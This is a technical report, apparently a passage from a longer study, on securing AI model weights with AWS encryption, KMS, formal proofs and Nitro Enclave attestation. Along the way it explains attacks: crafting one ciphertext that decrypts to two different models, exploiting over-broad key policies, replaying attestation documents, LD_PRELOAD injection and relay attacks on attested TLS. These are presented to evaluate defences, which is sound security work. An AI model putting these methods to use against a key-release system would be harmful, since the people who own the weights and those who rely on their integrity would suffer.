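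| Version of the SDK | Code that encrypts and frames messages | Code that manages data keys |
|---|---|---|
| .NET 4, Rust 1, Go 0.1 | compiled from Dafny | compiled from Dafny |
| Java 3 | handwritten | compiled from Dafny |
| Python 4 | handwritten | compiled from Dafny if the user installs the MPL |
| C, JavaScript, older Java and Python | handwritten | handwritten |

The Python version matters most here because much machine learning software is written in Python. AWS describes it as a "native Python implementation" and recommends adding the MPL. A Python program that loads weights without the MPL therefore runs none of the Dafny code.

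### From a weight file to an encrypted message

Suppose that an owner wants to encrypt a model called base-2. With the SDK's default settings, encryption goes as follows.

1. The program passes the weights to the SDK, together with a keyring and an encryption context. The keyring is an object that specifies the wrapping keys. The encryption context is a list of names and values, such as `"model"="base-2"`, which the SDK authenticates but does not encrypt.
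2. The keyring obtains a new 256-bit data key and encrypts it under every wrapping key on its list, for example by calling AWS KMS, Amazon's key service. An owner might use one wrapping key for each data centre.
3. The SDK picks a random message ID. From the ID and the data key, it derives the key that will encrypt the weights and a commitment value that identifies the data key. It does this with HKDF, a function that turns one key into several.
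4. It writes a header with the message ID, the encryption context, the encrypted copies of the data key, the frame length and the commitment value. The header gets an authentication tag.
5. It cuts the weights into frames of 4,096 bytes and encrypts each with AES-GCM. Each frame's tag also covers the message ID and the frame's type, number and length, so an attacker cannot reorder frames or move them to another message.
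6. It signs the message with ECDSA and appends the signature. The matching public key is in the encryption context.

To decrypt, the SDK reads the header and uses the keyring to unwrap one of the encrypted data keys. It then derives the other values again and checks the commitment, the tags and the signature.

Everyone who can decrypt the weights gets the data key and could use it to produce other weights with valid tags. The signature guards against this. AWS considers the signature unnecessary if the people who decrypt are as trustworthy as those who encrypt. The signature comes after the last frame, so a program that uses weights from a 1 TB file as they arrive will have used them before it can check the signature.

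When the SDK decrypts the weights, it also returns their encryption context, which AWS tells programmers always to compare with the context they expect. If the loader skips this check, an attacker who can write to the storage can replace base-2 with an older encrypted model from the same owner. The SDK decrypts the older model without an error because it is a genuine message under a wrapping key that the server is allowed to use.

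### One terabyte in frames

GCM's limit on message size already forces at least fifteen pieces for a 1 TB file. The SDK's default frames are far smaller than this limit requires:

```
frames of 4,096 bytes:          10¹² / 4,096           = 244,140,625
frame numbers available:        2³² − 1                = 4,294,967,295
```

A single message can therefore hold about 17.6 TB of weights at the default frame length. Each frame's number, nonce and tag take up 32 bytes in total, which adds 7.8 GB per terabyte of weights. Using frames of one mebibyte (2²⁰ bytes) reduces this overhead to about 30 MB per terabyte.

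Memory is a bigger obstacle. In the Go version, the function EncryptMessageBody takes the entire plaintext as one sequence, so encrypting a terabyte of weights requires enough memory for both the weights and the ciphertext. The Rust and .NET versions come from the same Dafny source, so they probably have the same problem. The Java version can encrypt a stream piece by piece, according to AWS, but its framing code has no Dafny proofs.

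An owner who wants to use the verified framing code could split the file into a thousand messages of 1 GB. The SDK gives each message its own data key, and the SDK's proofs apply to each message separately. The owner therefore has to write glue code that checks that all thousand parts are present and in the right order when the file is loaded. This could be done by putting a label such as `"part"="17"` in each message's encryption context and checking it during decryption.

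### Who keeps the nonces apart

Within a message, the frame counter and IVSeq make the nonces differ. The header tag uses 0 and the frames start at 1. Every message repeats this sequence, so the first frames of any two messages have the same nonce and must be encrypted with different keys.

At first AWS ensured this by using a new data key for each message and choosing nonces at random. It later added data key caching, which reduces calls to the key service by letting several messages share a data key. AWS's Python documentation explains that this made random nonces risky, because the nonces for every frame of those messages came from the same pool. The current design counts nonces within a message and derives a separate encryption key for each message. AWS puts the safe limit at 2³² messages per data key. The guarantee therefore depends on the frame counter, on the random number generator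 that supplies data keys and message IDs, and on HKDF receiving the right message ID.

AWS (2023) reported that version 4.0.0 of the SDK for .NET mistakenly left the message ID out of the HKDF call for older algorithm suites, which lack a commitment value. If two messages had shared a data key, they would have had the same encryption key and the same nonces. AWS judged that security was unaffected, presumably because every message had its own data key. The release also added two stray bytes to the data that the header tag covers. Version 4.0.1 corrected both errors.

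AWS had compiled this release from Dafny, but Dafny can only check code against formal contracts, and both mistakes broke a specification written in English. AWS uses a tool called Duvet to link the specification's requirements to places in the code and report any that nobody has covered. A programmer can still link a requirement to code that does something slightly different.

If the SDK's counter repeated a number, the layer below would not prevent encryption with the repeated nonce. The Rust version encrypts through aws-lc-rs, the Rust interface to AWS-LC. According to AWS's *nonce.rs*, the user is responsible for using each nonce only once per key. The interface stops programs from copying a nonce object and using it twice, but the SDK's Rust code builds a new object from raw bytes for every call, using a function whose name begins `assume_unique`.

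### Two models in one ciphertext

A valid AES-GCM tag shows that someone with the key made the ciphertext, but the same tag can also be valid under another key. An attacker who chooses two keys, K and K′, can build a ciphertext that passes the tag check under both.

She picks a nonce N and every ciphertext block except the last, which she calls X. Let S be the part of GHASH that comes from all the other blocks under K, and S′ the same under K′. With H = AES_K(0) and H′ = AES_K′(0), the two tags are:

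```
T  = AES_K(N ‖ 1)  ⊕ S  ⊕ X·H²
T′ = AES_K′(N ‖ 1) ⊕ S′ ⊕ X·H′²
```

She wants T = T′ and solves for X:

```
X = (AES_K(N ‖ 1) ⊕ AES_K′(N ‖ 1) ⊕ S ⊕ S′) / (H ⊕ H′)²
```

She knows both keys, so she can compute everything on the right. One block of junk at the end of the message is enough to make both tags match.

The ciphertext then decrypts to one plaintext under K and another under K′. Suppose the keystream under K starts with the byte A7, as in the LOAD and STOP example. A ciphertext that starts with A7 decrypts under K to a plaintext that starts with 00. To get 01 under K′, she needs a key whose keystream starts with A6. About one key in 256 does, so she finds one quickly. AWS uses the same pair of values in its example, where one user decrypts a message to "false" and another decrypts the same message to "true".

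Fixing many bytes under both keys this way would take too many attempts. For larger files, she can fill some blocks with data that makes sense under K and others with data that makes sense under K′. Each set of blocks looks random under the other key, so the file format must let a program skip the parts it doesn't use. A weight format whose header lists the position of every layer could work, provided she can make the first few bytes valid under both keys.

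The attack lets an attacker substitute weights but reveals nothing to her, since she must already know both keys and both contents. Suppose she prepares an encrypted model for a company. The header holds K wrapped for the safety reviewers and K′ wrapped for the production servers. The reviewers decrypt and approve one model, and the servers decrypt and run another. Comparing hashes of the encrypted file does not detect the substitution, because both sides have the same file.

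The commitment value in the header closes this gap. The SDK derives it from the data key using HKDF, which is built on a hash function. When a server unwraps K′, the SDK computes the commitment for K′, detects that it differs from the one in the header and refuses to decrypt. To get around this, the attacker would need two data keys with the same commitment value, which amounts to finding a collision in the hash function.

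Key commitment makes a message only 30 bytes longer. Since version 2.0, the SDK by default requires it for both encryption and decryption. Programs that still have old files can relax this rule with a setting called the commitment policy. A loader for newly encrypted weights should keep the default, because otherwise an attacker could send it a message in the old format, without key commitment.

### Two advisories about key commitment

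In December 2025, AWS found the same weakness in the S3 Encryption Client, which encrypts files for Amazon's S3 storage service, where a model owner may well keep weights. The client can store the encrypted data key in a separate "instruction file" next to the encrypted object. AWS's *Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* (2025) explains that an attacker could replace that key with another that also decrypts the ciphertext. AWS assigned six vulnerability numbers, one for each client (Java, Go, .NET, C++, PHP and Ruby), and knew of no workaround. It added key commitment in two releases, so that users could update every program to read the new format before any program began writing it.

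The advisory does not mention Dafny. The C++, PHP and Ruby clients are almost certainly handwritten, since AWS has no MPL for those languages. It is less clear from the advisory how AWS produced the other three, but all six shared the flaw because their common design had no commitment. A proof that the code followed that design would have succeeded without removing the flaw.

The second advisory, AWS's *CVE-2026-6550* (April 2026), concerns the Encryption SDK itself and describes a fault in the Python version's caching layer. If several clients with different commitment policies shared one key cache, a local user with valid credentials could bypass the stricter policy and produce ciphertext without key commitment, which could decrypt to several plaintexts. Presumably the cache returned an entry from a client with a looser policy, and the stricter client used that entry's algorithm without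 checking it.

This code was very probably handwritten, since the fault affected versions 2.0 to 2.5.1, 3.0 to 3.3.0 and 4.0 to 4.0.4, and only the 4.x versions can use the MPL. AWS fixed it in versions 3.3.1 and 4.0.5 of the Python SDK. Anyone who cannot upgrade can instead give each client its own cache. A contract could have caught this fault, unlike the S3 flaw, with a postcondition requiring that anything returned from the cache satisfy the client's own policy.

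### What the Dafny proofs take on trust

Dafny cannot check code in other languages, so it has to assume that external functions meet their contracts. In the Rust version, AWS keeps these functions in separate files for AES-GCM, HMAC, ECDSA, RSA, random numbers and calls to KMS. The AES-GCM file, for example, checks the lengths of the key, nonce and tag, calls AWS-LC and converts the result. In its decryption function, the error messages about wrong lengths all begin with "AESEncrypt", a harmless copying mistake. The file's own test encrypts six bytes and decrypts them again, which would miss any mistake shared by encryption and decryption. AWS also tests whether the versions in different languages can decrypt each other's messages, which would probably reveal such a mistake.

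AWS-LC's proof of AES-GCM does not cover the SDK's calls, because it holds only for calls without additional data and the SDK passes additional data with every frame.

The Dafny functions are connected to the programs that call them by code that a tool generates from descriptions of the SDK's interface. A comment in AWS's *encrypt.rs* labels this code "glue logic". Because a C# or Python program can break a precondition, the glue code has to check arguments at run time as it converts them. According to the MPL's changelog, the .NET version began enforcing the limits on user input during this conversion only in April 2024. Later that year, AWS fixed external Python functions that returned times in the wrong numeric type, and a Python cache that kept its lock after an unexpected error. The changelog also lists a 2023 fix for a "typo in encryption materials validation". If the typo was in the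 Dafny source, the proofs had relied on a faulty definition of valid materials.

The Dafny compilers are also part of the trusted base, along with the verifier, Boogie and Z3. AWS needs a separate compiler for each target language, and a bug in any of them could turn correct Dafny code into an incorrect program. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) describes a verifier and a compiler that both have correctness proofs. They handle a subset of Dafny with loops, recursion and arrays, and compile it to machine code through CakeML, which has its own verified compiler. AWS's SDK uses more of Dafny than this subset and needs to be compiled to Java, C#, Python, Rust and Go.

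Compiled programs also need a Dafny support library and their target language's runtime. AWS says the SDK removes plaintext data keys from memory as soon as possible, but Dafny contracts describe the values that functions return, not what remains in memory afterwards. In Java or Go, the garbage collector controls when memory is reused, so copies of a key may survive for some time. The contracts don't cover running time either.

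When the wrapping key is in KMS, the data key is fetched by a network client, which is ordinary code from AWS's general-purpose SDK for each language. The commitment check would stop the decryption if this client returned the wrong data key. But the client could write the right key to a log file without violating any proof in the Encryption SDK, and anyone with the log and the encrypted file could then read the weights.

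## AWS KMS: a machine-checked protocol and the code that implements it

AWS KMS, which can supply the AWS Encryption SDK with data keys, keeps its wrapping keys inside hardware security modules (HSMs), sealed computers built to hold keys. AWS has a machine-checked security proof for the protocol the HSMs use to share their top-level keys. The Java code that implemented the protocol in 2019 had no such proof, only tests and an automatic check of a much simpler property. AWS also has a verified engine that decides whether a policy permits a request.

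### Unwrapping one data key

Suppose that a server needs the data key for the model base-2 and sends KMS the encrypted copy. AWS's *Decrypt* gives the steps that follow:

1. A KMS host, one of the service's web-facing servers, authenticates the request. It reads from the ciphertext which wrapping key it needs, then looks up that key's policy and an encrypted copy of the key itself.
2. If the policies allow the request, the host sends the ciphertext, the encrypted wrapping key and the encryption context to an HSM over an encrypted session.
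3. The HSM decrypts the wrapping key with a domain key, which all HSMs in the group share.
4. It derives a one-purpose key K from the wrapping key and a nonce in the ciphertext, and decrypts the data key with K.
5. The data key goes back to the host over the session, and from there to the server over TLS.

The keys therefore form a chain:

```
domain key                protects   wrapping key
wrapping key + nonce      gives      K
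K                         protects   data key
data key                  protects   weights
```

Because K depends on the nonce, two data keys encrypted under the same wrapping key are normally encrypted with different AES-GCM keys. AWS offers no way to export a wrapping key in plaintext. The HSMs hold their secrets only in volatile memory, which they erase when they shut down or reset.

The data key does leave the HSM. AWS's *Internal communication security* gives the return of plaintext data keys as a reason for encrypting the sessions, so the software on the host handles the key that decrypts the weights. For an attested machine, KMS can instead encrypt its reply with that machine's public key.

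An attacker who obtained a domain key and the stored wrapping keys encrypted under it could decrypt the wrapping keys of every customer in that domain. The proof is about domain keys.

### Domains, tokens and operators

AWS's *Domains and domain state* defines a domain as a group of HSMs and operators in one AWS region, with a set of rules and domain keys. The operators include AWS employees, who sign their commands with hardware tokens. AWS creates a new domain key every day, re-encrypts the wrapping keys under it, and keeps several old domain keys for decryption only.

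The HSMs never communicate directly. To share its state, an HSM exports a domain token, which other servers deliver. The token lists the member HSMs with their public keys, the operators, and the rules for each command. It also contains the domain keys, encrypted to each member's public key, and a signature by the HSM that exported it.

Adding an HSM takes four steps:

1. Several operators sign a command that lists the new HSM's public keys.
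2. An HSM already in the domain checks that the signers satisfy its rules, and exports a new token. Its own state does not change yet.
3. A second command sends this token to every HSM on the new list.
4. Each HSM checks the command and the token, decrypts the domain keys with its own private key and adopts the new state.

If an attacker creates a key pair on a laptop and gets the public key onto the list, the HSM will encrypt the domain keys to that public key in step 2. The attacker can then read the domain keys, even though all the signatures are genuine and the encryption works correctly.

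The quorum rules are meant to prevent this. *A Machine-Checked Proof of Security for AWS Key Management Service* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2019) assumes that every quorum of n operators contains at least one honest member. If n is 2, an attacker would have to bribe two operators to add the laptop. The honest operator also has to check that a new public key belongs to a genuine HSM, because signing carelessly does as much damage as signing maliciously.

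### What the theorem states

Almeida and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, the domain management protocol behaves like an ideal authenticated encryption service. Their proof compares a real world, where the attacker interacts with the actual protocol, including its tokens and commands, with an ideal world, where a perfectly trusted service does the encryption. The ideal service's ciphertexts contain no information about the plaintexts, and it decrypts by looking up what it encrypted earlier, so it rejects every forgery. A separate program, called the simulator, produces everything else the attacker would expect to see.

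The attacker has to guess which world she is in. Her advantage is the difference between the probabilities that she answers "real" in each world. An advantage of 0 means she can't tell the worlds apart, and 1 means she always can.

The theorem bounds this advantage by the chance of breaking the cryptography underneath. The formula below is a simplified illustration of such a bound for a protocol built from these parts, not the exact statement in the paper:

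```
advantage  ≤  s·ε_sig  +  h·ε_pke  +  d·ε_ae
```

The first term covers signatures. Operators and HSMs hold s honest signing keys, and ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature under one of them. The second term covers the tokens. There are h HSMs with public encryption keys, and ε_pke limits what an attacker can gain from the domain keys encrypted to one HSM. The third term covers the d domain keys, and ε_ae is the attacker's advantage against authenticated encryption under one of them. Each ε is multiplied by the number of keys it applies to because the attacker needs to break only one.

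With invented numbers for 1,000 signing keys, 500 HSMs and ten years of daily domain keys:

```
s·ε_sig  =  1,000 · 10⁻³⁰  =  10⁻²⁷
h·ε_pke  =    500 · 10⁻³⁰  =  5 · 10⁻²⁸
d·ε_ae   =  3,650 · 10⁻²⁰  =  3.65 · 10⁻¹⁷
```

The sum is about 3.65 · 10⁻¹⁷, or one in 27 quadrillion, and nearly all of it comes from the third term.

Cryptographers assume the three chances are this small because decades of attacks have failed, but nobody has proved it. According to AWS's *Keys*, the HSMs' signing and agreement keys use the elliptic curve P-384, which is as vulnerable to a large quantum computer as the curves in TLS. Against an attacker with such a computer, ε_sig and ε_pke would be close to 1 and the bound would give no useful guarantee. The formula also leaves out the chance that a whole quorum of operators is corrupt, which would violate the theorem's assumption.

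### The EasyCrypt proof

Mathematicians can make mistakes in proofs like this one. *Cryptographic Protocol Verification in AWS* (Petcher, 2020) gives three published examples, including a wrong lemma about collisions in a proof for GCM. In another case, a misapplied assumption had hidden that OCB2, a different authenticated encryption algorithm, was completely insecure. Petcher adds that machine-checked proofs can be expensive and that a paper proof is sometimes good enough.

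For KMS, the team used EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptographic security. As *Machine-checked ZKP for NP-relations* (2021) explains, its users write algorithms, security goals and assumptions as programs that make random choices, and can then prove that two programs behave alike. A simple case, with a 16-byte message m, is:

```
program 1:   k = 16 random bytes      return k ⊕ m
program 2:   c = 16 random bytes      return c
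```

Someone who knows m but sees only the output can't tell which program produced it. To prove this, the user pairs every k in program 1 with the value c = k ⊕ m in program 2. The pairing is one-to-one, so paired values are equally likely, and both values in a pair give the same output.

A longer proof starts with the real protocol and changes it step by step into the ideal service. Some steps are exact, like this one, while others, such as replacing AES-GCM with perfect encryption, each add a small ε. The bound is the sum of these terms.

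In outline, the KMS proof has three layers:

- The lowest is about cryptography alone, in particular about encrypting the same domain keys to several HSMs at once.
- The middle layer is about trust. It establishes that honest HSMs accept only domain states that a proper quorum has approved, so that domain keys go only to genuine HSMs.
- The top layer relies on this secrecy to replace encryption under the domain keys with the ideal service.

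The proof is 15,000 lines long, of which 500 define the protocol. EasyCrypt checks the arguments, so a reader can concentrate on those 500 lines, the definition of the ideal service and the assumptions. The reader must also trust EasyCrypt and the automatic solvers it calls.

### The Java code beside the proof

The service that Almeida and colleagues describe had 16,500 lines of Java, 33 times as many as the protocol had in EasyCrypt. EasyCrypt did not check this code. AWS linked it to the design with integration tests, which run the parts of the service together, and a taint check.

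In a taint check, programmers annotate which variables may hold sensitive values and which functions make such values safe to send. A tool then follows the labels through every assignment and function call. AWS needed 323 annotations, about one for every 51 lines. The following lines show how a typical taint check treats four attempts to send something derived from a domain key:

```
send(domainKey)                               rejected
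send(encrypt(genuineHsm, domainKey))          accepted
send(encrypt(laptop, domainKey))              accepted
if domainKey[0] == 0:  send("yes")            accepted
```

Rejecting the first line is useful because the tool examines every path through the program, including error handling that no test has triggered. It can rule out a forgotten encryption step. It can also rule out a key being written to a log file, which the Encryption SDK's proofs do not rule out.

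The tool accepts the third line because it tracks whether the program encrypted a key, not which recipient it was encrypted for. Most taint checks would miss the fourth line because they track only copies, and this line reveals something about the key's first byte without copying it. The tool also relies on programmers' annotations, so it accepts a faulty encryption function if a programmer has marked it as safe.

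Some mistakes involve no secrets. AWS's description of a quorum command requires the HSM to verify each signature and then check that the *set* of signers satisfies a rule. If a programmer counted signatures instead of signers, one dishonest operator could submit the same signature twice and add a laptop to the domain. The EasyCrypt proof would still be correct and the taint check would still pass. An integration test would catch the mistake only if it included a duplicate signature.

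Simpler properties need far fewer annotations. *Continuous Compliance* (Kellogg, Schäf and colleagues, 2020) describes checks of such properties for Java programs at AWS. One check verifies that programs using KMS never request a data key shorter than 256 bits. The whole set of checks needed only 23 annotations in a scan of more than 68 million lines of AWS code. External auditors accepted the results in place of manual inspection for seven AWS services.

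### Published evidence since 2019

AWS has published little about the verification of KMS since then. Petcher's 2020 slides refer to the EasyCrypt proof but add nothing to it. Chapman and colleagues' 2024 overview of AWS's verified cryptographic software covers AWS-LC, two network protocol libraries and a random sampler, but not KMS. The 2026 survey *Formalization of security* cites the KMS protocol as one of the larger examples of EasyCrypt work.

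The service has changed since 2019. AWS's (2024) security policy for the HSM's government certification lists firmware 1.8.104 on hardware version 3.0. AWS's current documentation still describes quorums, domain tokens and shared domain keys, so the 2019 theorem probably applies to much of the present design. AWS does not appear to have said whether its engineers repeat the proof when they change the protocol, or how much of the 2019 Java code is still in use.

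The certification is a separate kind of evidence, and it covers only the module bounded by the HSM's case. The web-facing hosts, which handle policies and plaintext data keys, are outside that boundary.

### Who sent the request

The decryption steps that AWS lists for the HSM don't include a policy check. KMS has to authenticate the caller and confirm that it may use the key before the ciphertext reaches an HSM.

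AWS authenticates requests with a scheme called Signature Version 4. The customer has a long-term secret and derives a signing key from it with HMAC:

```
signing key = HMAC(HMAC(HMAC(secret, date), region), service)
signature   = HMAC(signing key, request)
```

An attacker who steals a signing key can use it only for one date, region and service. Petcher describes a machine-checked proof that signatures under the other keys still look random to this attacker. The proof has to rule out the attacker getting HMAC(secret, date) as the signature on some short request, because she could use this intermediate key to calculate every signing key for that date. The team therefore proved that no list of inputs to the HMAC chain is the beginning of another.

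The proof uses Quivela, a tool that AWS was developing for Coq. Quivela ignores negligible probabilities, so this proof gives no numerical bound, unlike the KMS proof. It also covers only the scheme, not the code that checks signatures on the KMS hosts.

### An authorization engine with proofs

Next, AWS decides whether the customer's policies allow the request. A single engine makes this decision for more than 200 AWS services, a billion times per second. KMS very probably relies on it too, because it uses the same policy mechanisms as other AWS services. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how AWS spent four years replacing the old Java engine with one written and proved in Dafny. The new engine went into service in early 2024 and was three times as fast as the old one.

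The central part of the specification is short. In simplified form:

```
if some statement denies the request:        ExplicitDeny
else if some statement allows it:            Allow
else:                                        ImplicitDeny
```

The rest defines when a statement matches a request, including wildcards, dates and other conditions. The team proved that the efficient code returns the same answer as the specification for every input. It also proved 52 lemmas about the specification, including one showing that a matching denial always overrides a permission.

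| Part of the new engine | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specification and proofs in Dafny | 11,570 |
| Assumptions about Java's standard libraries | 1,557 |
| Implementation in Dafny | 2,751 |
| Java code generated from the implementation | 3,303 |

The production code here is compiled from a program with proofs, unlike KMS's HSM software. The compiler that generates the Java has not been proved correct, and AWS found several bugs in it by compiling random programs. AWS wrote this compiler so that the old engine's maintainers could read and review the Java.

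The specification was harder to get right. AES-GCM has a published standard, but this engine had to match the old one, whose behaviour customers depended on. Random tests exposed 13 differences between an early specification and the old engine. AWS then ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests and found seven more.

One of these differences arose because the team had left out milliseconds to keep the proofs simple. If a policy allows access until 0.5 seconds after noon and a request arrives 0.7 seconds after noon, the old engine refuses it, but an engine that drops the milliseconds treats both times as noon and allows it. The final version matched the old engine on 10¹⁵ decisions, roughly as many as AWS makes in twelve days.

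### A mistaken policy

Suppose that the owner of base-2 wants only the program `loader` to decrypt its data key. A colleague, meanwhile, sets up a program called `build-bot` that needs to read its own encrypted log files. To save time, he gives it access to every key. The account now has two statements:

```
loader:       Allow   Decrypt   key for base-2
build-bot:    Allow   Decrypt   *
```

An attacker takes over `build-bot` and asks KMS to decrypt the data key for base-2. No statement denies the request, and the asterisk matches every key. If the key's own policy lets the account grant access this way, the correct answer is Allow, and a verified engine will always return it. The HSM then unwraps the data key, as its protocol requires.

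AWS warns against this mistake and recommends granting decryption in each key's policy. A general permission like the one for `build-bot` can also apply to keys in other accounts if those keys' policies allow it.

The owner can also add a statement to the key's policy that denies decryption to everyone except `loader`. The lemma about denials then guarantees that no permission elsewhere can override this denial. An administrator with permission to edit the key's policy can still delete the statement, which is the attack on a cloud account that Pattern Labs and Anthropic described.

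Owners can use software to look for such mistakes. AWS has several types of policy, and a request may depend on more than one of them. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) formalises how these types interact and presents an analysis tool built on that model. Such a tool can find that `build-bot` has access to base-2, but the owner has to recognise that this access is a mistake.

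## Releasing keys to attested machines: Nitro Enclaves and KMS

A KMS policy that allows only `loader` to decrypt a data key protects the key from other programs in the account, but anyone who steals `loader`'s credentials can use them from another machine. An owner of model weights can therefore require proof of which code is requesting the key, in addition to the credentials. On AWS, that code can run in a Nitro Enclave, a virtual machine that uses processors and memory taken from an ordinary virtual server, its parent. The enclave has no persistent storage, no remote login and no network connection except through the parent. Few of the programs that help release a key to an enclave have published formal proofs.

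### One key release, message by message

Suppose a loader in an enclave needs the data key for base-2, and the parent has already passed it the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), by the security auditing company Trail of Bits, and AWS's documentation describe the exchange that follows.

1. The loader generates an RSA key pair and keeps the private key in the enclave's memory.
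2. It passes the public key through a driver to the Nitro Hypervisor. The hypervisor returns an attestation document, the AWS form of an attestation report, which contains the public key, the time and the enclave's measurements. A chain of certificates links the document's signature to AWS's root certificate.
3. The loader opens a TLS connection to KMS through a proxy on the parent. It sends the encrypted data key with the attestation document in a field called `Recipient`, and signs the request with ordinary AWS credentials.
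4. KMS checks the document's signature and certificates, and rejects documents more than five minutes old. It then compares the measurements with the key's policy.
5. An HSM unwraps the data key. KMS encrypts it to the public key in the document and leaves the reply's usual plaintext field empty.
6. The loader decodes the reply, recovers the data key with its private key and starts decrypting the weights.

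| Step | Software that acts | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Key pair | loader, cryptographic library, random number generator | none known for RSA key generation as a whole |
| 2. Document | driver, Nitro Hypervisor | isolation of virtual machines on servers with the new Nitro Isolation Engine |
| 3. Request | KMS client, TLS library, proxy | some cryptographic routines |
| 4. Check | KMS hosts, authorization engine | the engine's decision |
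| 5. Reply | HSM, KMS hosts | the 2019 design for sharing domain keys |
| 6. Unwrapping | loader, cryptographic library | none known for decoding the reply |

In step 4, the authorization engine that AWS wrote in Dafny probably compares the measurements with the policy. Other code must first decode the document, check its signature and pass the right measurement to the engine. If that code passes one measurement in place of another, the engine will correctly compare the wrong measurement with the policy.

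The encryption in step 5 hides the data key but does not show who sent it. An attacker who controls the parent and can read and change the loader's messages can encrypt his own data key to the loader's public key, supply weights encrypted under that key, and make the loader run his model. TLS prevents this if the connection starts inside the enclave and the loader accepts only Amazon's certificates. The owner should build those certificates into the enclave image so that the measurements cover them.

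Trail of Bits thinks KMS most likely terminates the TLS connection and encrypts the reply outside the HSM. If so, the enclave has no protected channel to the HSM itself, and an AWS insider could in theory interfere with the traffic between them.

### What the measurements cover

AWS calls the measurements PCRs, after the registers that hold such hashes in security chips. Three of them cover the enclave's code:

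```
PCR0 = H(kernel ‖ command line ‖ archive 1 ‖ archive 2)
PCR1 = H(kernel ‖ command line ‖ archive 1)
PCR2 = H(archive 2)
```

H applies SHA-384 twice, with some zero bytes in between. Archive 1 contains the start-up programs and archive 2 contains the loader with its libraries and settings.

PCR0 does not record where one part of the enclave image ends and the next begins. If archive 1 is ABC and archive 2 is DEF, moving the C to the start of archive 2 leaves PCR0 unchanged, because the hypervisor still hashes ABCDEF and a correct SHA-384 routine always gives the same hash for the same input. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) reports no way to exploit this, but recommends also checking PCR1 and PCR2, which do change.

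A measurement identifies code but does not show that the code is safe. Trail of Bits compared three copies of two precompiled start-up programs, taking one copy of each from an AWS server, one from AWS's public repository and one from Trail of Bits' own build of the source. All three copies had different hashes. The differences do not show tampering, but an owner who approves an image containing these programs has to trust AWS's copies or analyse them.

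Changing the loader changes PCR0, so the owner must update the key's policy with every release. PCR8 avoids this by recording only the certificate that signed the image. However, an old loader with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so it passes the policy check. An attacker could start it, exploit the flaw and obtain the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. It also works with PCR0 if the owner leaves the old value in the policy.

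### Correct checks that release the key to an attacker

This simplified key service checks the signature and the code, but not the document's age:

```
release(document, encrypted_key):
    require  document has a valid AWS signature
    require  document.PCR0 == approved
    return   encrypt(document.public_key, unwrap(encrypted_key))
```

Suppose engineers prove that the service returns a key only if both conditions hold. On Monday, an attacker uses a brief side-channel attack to copy one enclave's private key and attestation document. On Friday, the owner stores base-3 under the same wrapping key. The attacker sends the service Monday's document with base-3's encrypted data key. Both conditions hold, so the service encrypts base-3's data key to the enclave's public key, and the attacker can decrypt it with the copied private key.

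The five-minute limit in KMS would stop him on Friday. A service can instead send a random value, called a nonce, and check that the document contains it, but KMS ignores the document's nonce field. KMS also doesn't tie the document to a particular request, so for five minutes the parent can attach a copied document to other requests. The parent cannot read the replies without the private key, but it may be able to confuse the loader by passing them on.

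Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a missing freshness check in a service Meta built for WhatsApp. The service processes private messages with AI inside trusted execution environments from AMD and NVIDIA. Its attestation reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client, so an attacker who broke into one environment once could have impersonated the service indefinitely. Meta fixed this by putting a random value from the client's TLS handshake into each report. The pre-launch audit found 28 issues in total, eight of high severity.

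Another of the 28 concerned environment variables, settings that a program reads when it starts. The service loaded them after the hardware had measured the code. An insider could have added a line like this:

```
LD_PRELOAD=/path/to/evil.so
```

This line makes Linux load the attacker's library into the program. On a weight server, that library could copy the plaintext weights from memory while the attestation report still showed the approved measurement. Meta now rejects dangerous environment variables. A Nitro Enclave's image includes its environment variables, so PCR0 covers them. However, a loader that takes settings from the parent instance at run time can have the same flaw.

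The owner can also make the attestation check irrelevant with a careless policy. Trail of Bits gives an example with two statements, shortened here:

```
account:        Allow   every operation
enclave role:   Allow   Decrypt   if PCR0 == approved
```

The first statement lets the account grant other roles access without attestation, as it did for `build-bot`, even though it appears to apply only to the account's root user. The owner can prevent this by naming a specific administrator there instead and making sure that administrator has no permission to decrypt.

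An owner who wants to prove to outsiders that only the enclave can use the key must also prevent later edits to the key's policy. The owner can add a statement that denies everyone permission to change the policy, but this makes updates difficult, and AWS's support staff can still restore a default policy.

### Proofs about attestation protocols

Researchers have analysed several attestation protocols with ProVerif, which assumes the cryptography is perfect and checks what an attacker can do by intercepting, repeating and changing messages. In 2021, Sardar, Musaev and Fetzer used it on Intel TDX, which isolates whole virtual machines. They found inconsistencies in Intel's documentation, resolved them in their model, and proved that such an attacker cannot forge an attestation report or learn the secret sent in response. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) points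 out that this work covers only attestation, not the protection of memory. The work also doesn't cover the code that creates and checks reports.

Later analyses found attacks on attested TLS, in which a client checks an attestation report while setting up the connection. A model owner who runs a key service might use attested TLS to send data keys to a loader. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) studied protocols in which the report replaces the server's certificate. The client learns which software the server runs, but not whose server it is. An attacker can divert the connection to any other machine running the same software, so one compromised machine anywhere endangers every client.

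Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, examined seven ways of linking a report to a connection during the TLS handshake. None of them prevented relay attacks. The simplest links the report to a random value from the client:

1. The client connects to the attacker and sends the value 7F3A.
2. The attacker connects to a genuine server and sends it the same value.
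3. The genuine server returns a report that contains 7F3A.
4. The attacker forwards this report to the client, which accepts it and sends its secrets to him.

The report is fresh and genuine, but it describes a different machine from the one at the other end of the connection. Meta's fix for the replay problem used a value of this kind, which alone does not prevent relaying. Adding the server's public key to the report stops this version of the attack as long as the attacker lacks the matching private key. Meta's updated specification and Edgeless Systems' product Contrast use both the value and the public key, but Sardar and colleagues still consider them vulnerable.

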